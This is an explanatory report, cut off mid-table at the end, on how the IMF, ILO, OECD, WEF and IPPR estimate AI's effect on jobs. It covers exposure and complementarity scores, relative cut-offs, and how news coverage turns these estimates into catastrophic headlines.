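# Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs by international and national bodies, and why some are framed as catastrophe

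## What do forecasts of AI and jobs measure?

Forecasts of the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on jobs estimate how many jobs it will change, remove or create. International organisations, governments and think tanks have published many of these forecasts since 2023, and their results differ widely. In *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024), Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote that almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. Two months later, a press release from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, gave a figure for the United Kingdom alone in its title, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024). In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), employers expect 89 million more jobs worldwide by 2032.

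These numbers measure different things. Georgieva's is a count of jobs in which AI could do or speed up some of the tasks. IPPR's is the worst of three outcomes that its researchers calculated from assumptions. The World Economic Forum's is the sum of what employers expect from five trends, of which AI is only a part. News reports can easily obscure these differences. The Malaysian newspaper The Star headlined its 2024 report on the IMF figure *Artificial intelligence will affect almost 40% of jobs, IMF says*, using "will affect" where Georgieva had written "exposed".

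### Who publishes the numbers

The IMF lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments, reviews its members' economic policies and advises their governments. Postelnyak (2025), in *How Does the IMF Finance Itself?*, calls it "a credit union for countries". Each member deposits a quota that broadly follows its weight in the world economy and sets its voting rights. Members pay no annual contribution, because a margin on loans covers the cost of lending and investment income covers the policy reviews and advice. The 40 per cent figure comes from IMF staff research, which Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) set out in *Gen-AI*. Jaumotte (2024), in the slides for a talk about that research, also titled *Gen-AI*, included the usual notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily the IMF's, but the IMF's managing director had already published the figure under her own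 name.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency that sets international labour standards. Governments, employers' organisations and trade unions from 187 member states run it, and it advises all of them. According to *Investing in decent work for social justice*, an ILO brochure for possible donors, member states pay fixed dues, and voluntary contributions make up almost half of the budget. IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions, cites internal documents showing that the ILO could lose up to 295 posts, around eight per cent of its staff, because of a funding shortfall.

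The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares the policies of its members, most of them rich countries, and advises their governments. The OECD says that a Council of all its members governs it and that they provide most of its money. They pay one part of the core budget in equal shares and the other in proportion to the size of their economies.

The World Economic Forum (WEF) is a private foundation in Geneva with no member governments, best known for its yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Its *Financial statements* list membership, partnership and registration fees and donations among its income, and its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) gives a record 973 partners. The WEF addresses both companies and politicians, and large employers answer its jobs survey.

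IPPR is a registered charity that aims to move British policy in a progressive direction and was an early advocate of the minimum wage. Foundations, companies, unions, local councils and government departments fund its work, and it takes no money from political parties. IPPR's *How we are funded* lists the Laudes Foundation as its largest donor in 2022, with more than £400,000, and Microsoft as giving between £30,000 and £40,000 in 2021.

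### One occupation, ten tasks

Most of the published numbers come from a task-based approach, in which researchers rate each task in a job and add up the ratings instead of judging the occupation as a whole.

Suppose a country has 1,000 bookkeepers for small firms. Each works 40 hours a week, serves 20 clients and divides the week equally among ten tasks. AI can help with six of them: entering receipts, matching payments to invoices, sorting expenses, drafting invoices, writing reminders to late payers and preparing the monthly report. It cannot help with the other four, which are visiting the client, questioning the owner about odd payments, advising on a loan, and signing off the accounts and answering for mistakes.

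Exposure is the degree to which AI could perform or speed up the tasks in a job. A bookkeeper's job would be 60 per cent exposed if AI could help with six of its ten tasks. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes one method in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether it could do a task at least as well as a person in half the time. Other researchers have asked AI experts or the workers themselves, or have compared the wording of patents with the wording of job descriptions. The resulting ratings are opinions about what AI can do now or may soon be able to do, and they can go out of date as the technology improves.

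Estimates also depend on how tasks are added up. Some researchers weight each task by its importance to the job, while others count all tasks equally. If the bookkeeper's six exposed tasks took only 12 of 40 hours, the job would be 60 per cent exposed by number of tasks but 30 per cent exposed by hours. To count exposed jobs across an economy, researchers must also decide how exposed a job has to be to qualify. If the threshold is half of a job's tasks, all 1,000 bookkeepers count as exposed workers, even though 40 per cent of their tasks are not exposed. "Sixty per cent of this job is exposed" therefore means something very different from "60 per cent of jobs are exposed", though the two are easy to confuse.

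Exposure alone does not distinguish workers whom AI helps from workers it replaces. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a measure of complementarity, the degree to which AI is likely to help workers rather than replace them. It accounts for the social, ethical and physical setting of the work and the level of skill required. On an imaginary scale from 0 to 10, the bookkeeper might score 7, since somebody has to sign the accounts and clients want to talk to a person about a loan. A data-entry clerk with the same exposure, six tasks out of ten, might score 2. Economists writing on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2024) argued that highly exposed workers are more likely to gain from AI if their complementarity is also high, while those with lower complementarity risk weaker demand for their labour, lower wages and, in extreme cases,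 job losses.

Augmentation is the use of AI to increase what a worker produces while the worker keeps the job. If software halves the time each of the six exposed tasks takes, they need 12 hours a week instead of 24, and the week's work falls from 40 hours to 28. A bookkeeper who still works full time can then serve 28 clients instead of 20. The job is 60 per cent exposed, but even with the software in full use, the same work needs only 30 per cent less labour.

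### From exposure to unemployment

An AI that can do a task puts people out of work only if firms adopt it and need fewer workers for each unit of output as a result. The number of jobs lost then depends on how demand for the output changes, and unemployment depends on whether the workers who lose their jobs find other work.

Suppose firms employing half of the 1,000 bookkeepers buy the software, while the other firms find it too expensive or have clients who object. In the standard economic model of automation, a firm compares the cost of doing each task with a worker and with a machine, and chooses the cheaper. Exposure ratings lack the information for this comparison because, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, they are not linked to wages, prices or investment costs and do not estimate how likely adoption is, which can also depend on law, ethics and custom.

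In firms that adopt the software, each client now takes 1.4 hours a week instead of 2, so their 10,000 clients need 350 bookkeepers instead of 500. The 150 lost jobs are 15 per cent of the occupation. That percentage is the share of working time that is exposed, multiplied by the share of that time that the software saves and by the share of the occupation in firms that adopt it.

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

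This is displacement, the loss of existing jobs to AI before any new jobs are counted. Four of the ten tasks still need a person, so the software has not taken over anyone's whole job, but the firms have spread the remaining work over fewer people. The calculation also assumes the ten tasks will stay the same, which is a weakness of exposure ratings generally. If banks began to send every payment to the tax office in a standard form, nobody would need to match payments to invoices, and a rating of that task would not help predict the bookkeeper's future.

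Firms with lower costs can also charge less, and small businesses that used to do their own accounts may then hire a bookkeeper. If 6,000 of them do, at 1.4 hours a week each, they create work for 210 more bookkeepers. Net change is the number of jobs created minus the number displaced over a stated period, so here it is 210 minus 150, a gain of 60. If a bookkeeper kept her job throughout, that job is 60 per cent exposed but was not displaced, and her occupation grew by 6 per cent.

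The 6,000 clients may not come. The gain turns into a loss if fewer than about 4,300 do, and whether they come depends on the product. Citing the economist James Bessen, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that households may not want many more cars or fridges as they grow richer, but do tend to want more health care. The same rise in productivity can therefore cut jobs in one industry and add them in another. The size of the saving matters too. Economists use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are only slightly better than the workers they replace. Firms may still buy them to cut costs, but productivity hardly rises, so little new demand follows to make up for the lost jobs. New kinds of work can add jobs, as app development and drone piloting have done.

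Even a net gain can leave people out of work, because the new jobs may go to others. If 110 of the 150 displaced bookkeepers find a job within a year, 40 are still unemployed even though the occupation has grown by 60. Most task-based models leave out this unemployment, since economists who use them usually assume that displaced workers move straight into other work, perhaps at lower pay. In practice the search takes time, skills do not match and wages are slow to adjust. Moving to a similar role can also be difficult, because 44 per cent of the roles most similar to a declining role are themselves expected to decline, according to the WEF's latest report.

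### Scenarios, forecasts and horizons

A scenario shows what would follow from a set of assumptions, whether or not that outcome is likely. Everything said about the bookkeepers after the 60 per cent figure is a scenario, and other assumptions give very different results for the same occupation.

| Assumptions for 1,000 bookkeepers, all 60 per cent exposed | Displaced | Created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
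| Every exposed job disappears | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| All firms adopt, no new clients | 300 | 0 | −300 |
| Half of the firms adopt, no new clients | 150 | 0 | −150 |
| All firms adopt, enough new clients for 300 more jobs | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Half of the firms adopt, 6,000 new clients | 150 | 210 | +60 |

A headline writer could get "AI to wipe out 1,000 bookkeeping jobs" from the top row. That is catastrophic framing, wording that presents the effect on jobs as a disaster. Other common examples are "tsunami" and "apocalypse". From the bottom row, the same writer could get a cheerful headline about the same people and software.

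A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen by a given date. "There will be 1,060 bookkeepers in 2032" is a forecast that anyone can check in 2032. The period that a forecast or scenario covers is its horizon. The 60 per cent figure has no horizon because it describes what AI could do with ten tasks, whether or not any firm ever buys the software.

Most published figures are of that last sort. The IMF's 40 per cent is the share of jobs exposed to AI, with no date attached, and Georgieva called the net effect of AI "difficult to foresee". IPPR's figure of 8 million job losses (7.9 million before rounding) assumes that AI replaces every job at risk, as in the top row of the table. In IPPR's best case, nobody loses a job. The WEF does forecast 217 million jobs created and 128 million displaced by 2032, but those counts cover all five trends. The employers' answers put the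 net effect of AI alone at only 0.4 million more jobs. None of the three bodies' figures estimates how many people will be unemployed.

The research literature has the same gap. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed assess only whether machines could technically replace labour. Few look at whether firms adopt AI, and few assess the potential for new jobs. The reviewers knew of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations. These omissions make it hard to judge the overall effect on unemployment. The reviewers also found no agreement on what a high exposure score means for the worker, who may have to retrain for the same job, move to a different occupation, or go without work.

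## How does the IMF reach 40 and 60 per cent of jobs?

The IMF's figures are the shares of workers in occupations with high exposure to AI. Cazzaniga and colleagues ranked occupations by a score of AI exposure and labelled the upper half "high exposure". About 40 per cent of the world's workers, and about 60 per cent of workers in advanced economies, were in that half. The researchers then grouped these workers by a second score, for complementarity.

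### Scoring exposure

The exposure score is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) presented it in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* as a dataset for other researchers. They based it on human abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, describes more than 800 occupations by how much each draws on 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Felten and colleagues compared these abilities with ten uses of AI, including image recognition, translation, language modelling, speech recognition and strategy games.

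Survey respondents rated how closely each use of AI relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. The ten ratings for an ability add up to a total, A. An occupation's exposure is the average of these totals over its abilities, weighted by how prevalent (L) and how important (I) each ability is in the job:

exposure = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I), over all 52 abilities

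Suppose there were only two abilities, oral comprehension with a total of 6 and arm-hand steadiness with a total of 2. If L × I for telemarketers is 20 for comprehension and 1 for steadiness, they score (120 + 2) ÷ 21, or 5.8. If L × I for dishwashers is 5 for comprehension and 15 for steadiness, they score (30 + 30) ÷ 20, or 3.0.

Telemarketing's score of 5.8 has meaning only in comparison with dishwashing's 3.0. It suggests that telemarketing is closer to what AI does than dishwashing is, not that AI can do 58 per cent of a telemarketer's job. No step of the calculation measures how well AI performs. The respondents judged whether listening is related to translation, and the answer is the same for good and bad translation software.

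The same exposure to AI can lead to augmentation or replacement. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), Felten and colleagues gave the example of a telemarketer, who might read out prompts that a language model supplies during the call or might lose the job to a bot.

### Scoring complementarity

Pizzinelli and colleagues built the complementarity score from the same database. They reasoned that AI is less likely to replace people in jobs where errors have grave consequences or customers want to deal with a person. O\*NET rates every occupation from 0 to 100 on 57 "work contexts", the physical and social conditions of the job. The researchers picked 11 of these by their own judgement and sorted them into five components. They added a sixth, the education and training the job requires, reasoning that occupations with long training can more easily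 build AI skills into it. The complementarity score, written θ (theta), is the average of the six components divided by 100.

Pizzinelli and colleagues use lawyers and telemarketers, who have about the same exposure to AI, to show why complementarity matters. The component scores in this table are illustrative.

| Component | Lawyer | Telemarketer |
|---|---|---|
| Communication (face-to-face talks, public speaking) | 85 | 50 |
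| Responsibility (for results, for other people's health) | 50 | 40 |
| Physical conditions (outdoor work, closeness to others) | 35 | 40 |
| Criticality (cost of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions) | 75 | 50 |
| Routine (a higher score means less routine) | 75 | 50 |
| Education and training | 100 | 40 |
| θ | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Among real occupations θ runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. Pizzinelli and colleagues use it to lower each occupation's exposure, starting from the occupation with the least complementarity:

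adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

If both jobs have an exposure of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lawyer's adjusted exposure is 0.90 × 0.61, or 0.55, and the telemarketer's is 0.90 × 0.86, or 0.77. The higher the adjusted figure, the greater the risk of replacement. (A bracket is missing from the formula in the staff note's annex. Anyone who applies it as printed will find that lawyers have almost no exposure at all.)

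The lawyer's protection depends on social attitudes, which can change. People who come to trust AI with medical diagnoses may one day trust it with legal advice too. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore also tried multiplying the adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, the lawyer's figure rises to 0.72 and the telemarketer's to 0.84, which halves the gap between them.

The score is also sensitive to the education and training component. With all six components, more exposed occupations tend to have slightly higher complementarity (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). Without education and training, the correlation falls to −0.21, and more exposed occupations tend to have lower complementarity. The reassuring result for exposed professionals therefore depends largely on the assumption that long training helps people learn to work with AI, which the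 researchers argue for but do not test.

### From scores to shares of jobs

Cazzaniga and colleagues based the 40 and 60 per cent on the plain exposure scores, not the adjusted ones. They labelled every occupation above the median score "high exposure", then split those occupations at the median of θ into high and low complementarity. Lawyers and telemarketers both count as exposed, but lawyers have high complementarity and telemarketers have low. The researchers applied these labels to ILO employment data for 142 countries, which sort workers into 72 broad occupational groups, and averaged the results across countries, weighted by working-age population.

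| Share of employment, per cent | High exposure | With high complementarity | With low complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60 | 27 | 33 |
| Emerging market economies | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Low-income countries | 26 | 8 | 18 |

The statement that AI may harm about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies comes from dividing the 33 per cent in the top row by the share of all jobs that are exposed. The same calculation gives 60 per cent in emerging markets and almost 70 per cent in low-income countries. Poorer countries have a smaller share of exposed jobs, but a larger share of those jobs are of the vulnerable kind, such as clerical work.

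The exposed share varies widely around these averages, from 46 to 78 per cent among advanced economies and from 4 to 46 per cent among low-income countries. Using more detailed occupational categories for six countries, Cazzaniga and colleagues estimate that almost 70 per cent of British workers are in exposed jobs, compared with about 60 per cent of Americans, 41 per cent of Brazilians and 26 per cent of Indians. Most of the difference comes from the kinds of work people do. Britain has many managers, professionals and clerks, while most Indians work in farming, crafts or low-skilled manual jobs.

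Within countries, exposure is higher among women and graduates. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that 68 per cent of American women work in exposed occupations, compared with 51 per cent of men. India is the exception to this gender pattern, because many women there work on farms. In most of the six countries they studied, about 90 per cent of graduates are in exposed jobs, mainly ones with high complementarity. Vulnerable jobs are spread fairly evenly from low to high earners, unlike in earlier waves of automation, which affected middle earners most. The jobs that AI is likely to help are concentrated among high earners.

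High complementarity does not make a job safe. Cazzaniga and colleagues note that workers without AI skills may lose out even in an occupation that gains, and that higher productivity could reduce the number of people an occupation needs. They also classify some jobs differently from Pizzinelli and colleagues. The staff note uses surgeons as an example of high exposure, but the earlier paper placed them in the low-exposure half.

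### What a relative cut-off can show

The IMF's 40 per cent depends on which occupations have exposure scores above the median. If AI improved equally at everything and every score doubled, the median would double too, the same occupations would stay above it, and the figure would still be 40 per cent. It can change only if some occupations overtake others in the ranking, or if people change the work they do.

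If a country's workers were spread evenly over the list, 50 per cent of them would count as exposed. In advanced economies, 60 per cent of workers are in the upper half of the list, compared with 26 per cent in low-income countries. These percentages don't measure how much of anyone's job AI can do.

Three months before the staff note came out, Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that the index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of exposed workers, and that their complementarity score had the same limitation. All five are among the staff note's eight authors, and the note repeats that the scores are relative. Its summary nevertheless presents the 40 per cent as a fact about global employment.

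The IMF's headline figures depend on using the median exposure score as the cutoff, and nothing about AI makes the median a better choice than a higher cutoff. Using American job titles, Pizzinelli and colleagues found 54.6 per cent of employment in the half of occupations most exposed to AI, 26.0 per cent in the top quarter and 6.9 per cent in the top tenth. In the staff note itself, Cazzaniga and colleagues counted only the top 30 per cent of exposure scores for their model of incomes, to make the results comparable with past automation.

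Comparisons between countries are more reliable. About 40 per cent of British workers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with almost 30 per cent of Americans and fewer than 15 per cent of Brazilians, Colombians or South Africans. The countries rank in the same order as when the cut-off is the median, and the gaps between them are proportionally larger. A relative cut-off can therefore support the claim that more of the work in Britain than in Brazil is exposed to AI, but not a claim about how many jobs AI can do in either country.

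Other exposure indices also give more stable rankings than totals. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) used seven AI models to rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. Giving the models more context mainly shifted the overall level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking. The study's count of exposed workers was below an established benchmark at one weighting and above it when it counted only direct exposure.

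### Fixed tasks and the same job everywhere

The staff note lists further limits. It holds the size of each sector and the tasks in each occupation constant, and therefore describes its exposure results as more relevant to the short and medium term than to the long term. It treats everyone in an occupation alike, although one firm may invest in AI and train its staff while a competitor does neither. It also leaves out the cost and speed of adoption, so its figures do not indicate when jobs would be affected.

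They also assume that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country. The scores come from descriptions of American jobs, and an accountant in Malawi receives the same score as one in Ohio. Pizzinelli and colleagues defend this by arguing that workers with different equipment usually have different job titles. For example, a factory worker with almost no machinery counts as a manufacturing labourer, and one with more counts as a machine operator.

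Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, tested the assumption. They adapted the index of Felten and colleagues to surveys in which workers describe what they do at work, and extended it to 108 countries with about 89 per cent of the world's employment. Workers in low-income countries scored about 0.8 standard deviations below those in high-income countries (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical American worker's score lies from the American average). Most of that gap came from people with the same job title doing different tasks, and computer use and education accounted for much of the variation between countries. The IMF method misses these differences, so its figure of 26 per cent for low-income countries is probably too high relative to its 60 per cent for advanced economies.

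Poorer countries may also find it harder to use AI in the jobs that are exposed. Cazzaniga and colleagues assessed this separately with an AI Preparedness Index, which combines measures of digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. Richer countries generally score higher. The exposure figures do not include the index, so a country with poor internet access can have many "exposed" jobs that AI will not affect for years.

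### Moves between jobs in Britain and Brazil

Whether an exposed worker suffers depends partly on which other jobs that worker can move into. To study this, Cazzaniga and colleagues used household surveys from the United Kingdom and Brazil that interview the same people over five quarters. They labelled past jobs by exposure to AI and complementarity with it, then tracked how workers moved between them.

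In an average year, 29.8 per cent of British graduates and 43.7 per cent of Brazilian graduates changed occupation, compared with 27 and 38 per cent of workers without a degree. The researchers counted any change in a worker's occupation code from one quarter to the next, even with the same employer, so they may have included some workers whose job stayed the same but was described differently.

More than a third of the graduates who left exposed jobs with low complementarity moved to jobs with higher complementarity. They usually moved in their twenties and thirties, and the move tended to raise their pay in both countries. Workers without a degree were less likely to make this move. In Brazil, people who went from exposed to unexposed occupations tended to lose hourly pay, and about a fifth of those who had been in formal work ended up in informal work. Older workers who lost a job were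 less likely than others to have a new one a year later.

These patterns come from years in which the starting jobs still existed. If many graduates get their first experience in clerical work, cutting it would hurt people who have never held such a job as well as those who hold one now. Cazzaniga and colleagues raise this possibility, but also suggest that AI could help beginners gain experience faster. They cite a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of the least experienced staff most. Data on past job moves cannot show which effect is stronger.

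### A model of incomes

The staff note also includes income scenarios from a model of the British economy. In the model, firms can use labour or capital for each task, and AI moves some tasks from labour to capital. AI also shifts demand towards occupations with high complementarity and can raise productivity. Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential and that the share of national income paid as wages falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in Britain between 1980 and 2014.

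In the first scenario, complementarity is weak. Output rises by almost 10 per cent, and wage inequality falls because high earners do more of the work that AI takes over. In the second scenario, with strong complementarity, output rises by about as much, but the total income of low earners falls by 2 per cent while that of high earners rises by almost 8 per cent. The third scenario adds a large productivity gain of close to 1.5 percentage points a year over the first ten years. Output then grows by 16 per cent and everyone gains, from about 2 per cent for low earners to almost 14 per cent for high earners.

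Wealth inequality grows in all three, because AI raises the return on capital and the rich own most of it. The researchers left out taxes and benefits that governments might change in response.

The size of the fall in wages' share of income is an assumption, taken from a period when trade, weaker unions and higher profit margins also affected that share. The model cannot forecast unemployment because it assumes that people supply a fixed amount of labour, so AI can reduce their pay but cannot leave them without work. The staff note therefore gives a count of exposed jobs and a range of possible incomes, but no estimate of job losses to connect the two.

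### The figures since 2024

Almost three years later, Georgieva (2026) still wrote, in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, that roughly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and about 60 per cent in advanced economies are exposed to AI. By then AI had become much more capable. At the fund's annual meetings in Bangkok that month, the IMF economist Divya Kirti described systems that can do work that takes a person a whole day, such as building a model to find out what drives a firm's sales.

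AI's reach may have grown even though the figures haven't changed, because they count jobs by their exposure relative to other jobs, and that need not change as AI improves. When Felten and colleagues recalculated their index in 2023 with language modelling as the only use of AI, the ranking changed little, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. Pizzinelli and colleagues noted that the index covers software that finds patterns and makes predictions, including text and image generators, but not systems that act autonomously or work with robots. To capture the change since 2024, researchers would need an absolute measure of what AI can do, probably one that includes AI agents.

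Georgieva did give one different number, putting exposure in low-income countries at 23 per cent instead of the staff note's 26, according to a report from Nigeria's Daily Trust that allAfrica (2026) republished. Newer employment data or a slip could explain the difference. She reportedly attributed poor countries' lower exposure to their slower adoption of AI, but the staff note's exposure score doesn't include adoption. Low-income countries score lower because more of their people do manual work.

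The wording has also changed in news reports. allAfrica's headline, *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs*, gave the share for advanced economies as the share for the world, though the article itself has the correct 40 per cent. Liu (2026), in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, a feature for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported Georgieva as warning that AI could augment, downgrade or eliminate around 40 per cent of jobs over time. An exposed job could undergo any of these changes or none, and the staff note has no estimate of how many jobs will undergo each. In Bangkok, Georgieva called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" (The Irish Times, *'A slow-moving tsunami'*, 2026).

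The IMF managing director's October post does not forecast how many jobs will be lost. She wrote that it was "still too early to predict the toll on employment". She did project that AI would add perhaps half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. That comes to about 5 per cent in total, half the gain for Britain in the staff note's least productive scenario. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is for the world over ten years and the other is for a single country after full adoption. Still, the third scenario, the only one in which everyone's income rises, looks some way from what she now expects.

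The IMF's Kirti also said in Bangkok that developing countries in Asia must create 150 million new jobs over the next ten years. This is the number of jobs the region's young population will need even if AI replaces nobody, not a forecast of jobs lost to AI. But a headline on the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) put the number directly after a statement that AI has cut demand for hiring by 10 per cent, as though one caused the other.

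## Why do the ILO and the OECD report smaller shares of jobs at risk?

The IMF counts a job as exposed if its occupation ranks in the upper half for exposure to AI. The ILO and the OECD rate work against a fixed standard, and their lowest figures count only jobs that machines could largely take over. The ILO's index of exposure to generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) places about a quarter of the world's workers in jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3 per cent in its top band. The OECD's estimates of jobs at high risk from all kinds of automation rose from 9 per cent in 2016 to 27 per cent in 2023. The OECD published the 2016 estimate in response to a much larger one that two Oxford researchers had published in 2013.

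### Rating whole occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation. They used O\*NET, the database of American occupations that the IMF's researchers later used. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do every one of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

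To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne assumed that work would resist automation for a decade or two if it involved handling objects in cluttered or changing surroundings, creativity, or understanding and persuading people. They chose nine O\*NET ratings that indicate how much of this work an occupation involves, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 labels and used it to calculate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk, and in 2010 these employed 47 per cent of American workers, or about 65 million people. Another 19 per cent worked in medium-risk occupations (0.3 to 0.7), and 33 per cent in low-risk ones.

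Frey and Osborne checked the model by fitting it to half of the labels and predicting the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, so the labels follow a consistent pattern across occupations. But if the researchers were wrong about what machines could do, the model would repeat their error. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point to some surprising results, such as a high probability of automation for cooks and waiters.

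The paper also supports two readings of its main number, 47 per cent. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and that the pace of automation would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance. But they also gave readers some reason to take the figure as a forecast of lost jobs. They suggested treating the probabilities as a rough timeline, and expected a first wave in which computers would replace most transport and logistics workers and the bulk of office support staff.

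### Rating individual workers

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected to Frey and Osborne's estimates in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, which the OECD commissioned, because people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but only 24 per cent of American bookkeeping clerks do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. They had given retail salespeople a 92 per cent probability, but only 4 per cent of those salespeople do their job without either.

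Arntz and colleagues used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks people in many countries what they do at work. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities vary with American respondents' reported tasks, education, income, industry and firm size. Risk was lower in jobs that involved more cooperation or required more education, and higher in jobs that involved more selling, exchanging information or working with fingers and hands. They then used these relationships to predict a risk for each worker in 21 countries.

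The survey records only broad occupational groups, each of which covers several of Frey and Osborne's occupations. The researchers therefore assigned each American respondent every automation probability that might apply, then repeatedly adjusted the weights to favour those that best fitted the person's tasks, until the weights stopped changing. Keeping the 70 per cent cut-off, they estimated that 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk, which was also the average for the 21 countries.

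An imaginary country with 1,000 bookkeepers and 1,000 teachers shows how the unit of analysis can produce a gap of this size.

| Imaginary workers | Risk, rating whole occupations | Risk, rating each worker |
|---|---|---|
| 240 bookkeepers who work alone | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 760 bookkeepers who deal with colleagues or clients | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 teachers | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Average risk | 0.51 | 0.51 |
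| Share of workers above 0.7 | 50 per cent | 12 per cent |

The technology and the average risk are the same in both columns. Rating whole occupations gives everyone a risk close to 0 or 1, so every bookkeeper is above the 0.7 cut-off for high risk. Rating each worker moves most people towards the middle, and most bookkeepers drop just below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.55, both methods would put half of the country's jobs at high risk.

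Arntz and colleagues found that, in the American data, Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster at the two extremes, while the worker-level ones do not. Part of the difference must be real, because bookkeepers do not all do the same tasks. Part is probably statistical, because predictions from a regression usually vary less than the data behind them, so fewer land above a high cut-off. Many of the other 91 per cent of jobs may lie just below the cut-off, so the 9 per cent figure does not imply that they are safe. Both studies also depend on the same 70 labels from 2013.

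The share of jobs at high risk ran from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria. Most of the variation between countries came from people in the same industry or occupation doing different tasks. Education also mattered. Austrians do fewer automatable tasks than Americans with the same schooling, which on its own would put Austria's share 2.2 percentage points below the American one. But Austria has more workers with low or medium qualifications, which adds 5.5 points. Countries that had invested more in information technology had fewer jobs at risk, perhaps because machines were already doing the automatable work.

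### The OECD's 14 and 27 per cent

The OECD's next estimate, in 2018, covered 32 countries. It still used the survey and analysed individual workers, but it used finer occupational categories and stayed closer to the three kinds of work that Frey and Osborne had expected to resist automation. By this estimate, 14 per cent of jobs were highly automatable, with a risk above 70 per cent, and another 32 per cent could change substantially, with a risk between 50 and 70 per cent. The total, 46 per cent, is close to Frey and Osborne's figure for the United States alone. As in the imaginary country, much of the dispute depends on how one counts the people in the middle.

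The press reported the OECD's 14 per cent as both bad news and good news. Robotics & Automation News' *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018) presented a technical possibility as a loss in its headline, though the article used the OECD's own phrase, "highly automatable". Comms Business' *AI job displacement fears overstated say OECD* compared the same figure with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent and presented it as good news.

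The OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2023 put 27 per cent of employment in occupations at high risk, nearly double the 14 per cent of five years earlier, but the method had also changed. Experts had rated how easily machines could replicate about 100 skills and abilities, and an occupation counted as high risk if it relied on more than 25 that were easy to automate. The estimate again classified whole occupations, and a job could count as high risk even if most of the skills it needed were hard to automate. The rise therefore does not measure how far AI advanced in those five years. The 27 per cent also covers every automation technology, including robots.

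*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) describes an index, based on the OECD's survey, of how exposed jobs are to generative AI alone. It uses language models to rate whether AI could meaningfully cut the time each task in the survey takes, and weights the ratings by how often people do the task. On this index, computing professionals and technicians are the most exposed group, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals, while refuse workers and kitchen helpers are among the least exposed. In 2013, Frey and Osborne placed most professionals in the low-risk group and expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers.

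### How the ILO scores a job

The ILO first built its index in 2023, using only a language model's ratings. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, ILO researchers asked ChatGPT to rate how far generative AI could automate each task in the ILO's international classification of occupations, and to justify each rating. The classification does not record how important each task is, so the researchers weighted all tasks in an occupation equally.

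A language model may misjudge its own abilities, and its ratings may repeat what people commonly write about AI and work. For the 2025 version, the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute therefore brought in people. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, describe the steps:

1. The researchers took 29,753 tasks from Poland's national classification, which maps directly onto the ILO's.
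2. They asked 1,640 workers to judge how far generative AI could automate a representative sample of 2,861 of these tasks.
3. Experts reviewed the workers' judgements and adjusted them.
4. The researchers trained a model on the adjusted scores and used it to predict scores for the remaining tasks.
5. They combined the task scores into scores for occupations.

For each occupation, they calculated the mean and spread (standard deviation) of its task scores. The table applies this to four imaginary jobs with ten tasks each, including the bookkeeper from the start of the report.

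| Imaginary job | Task scores | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typist | five at 0.8, five at 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
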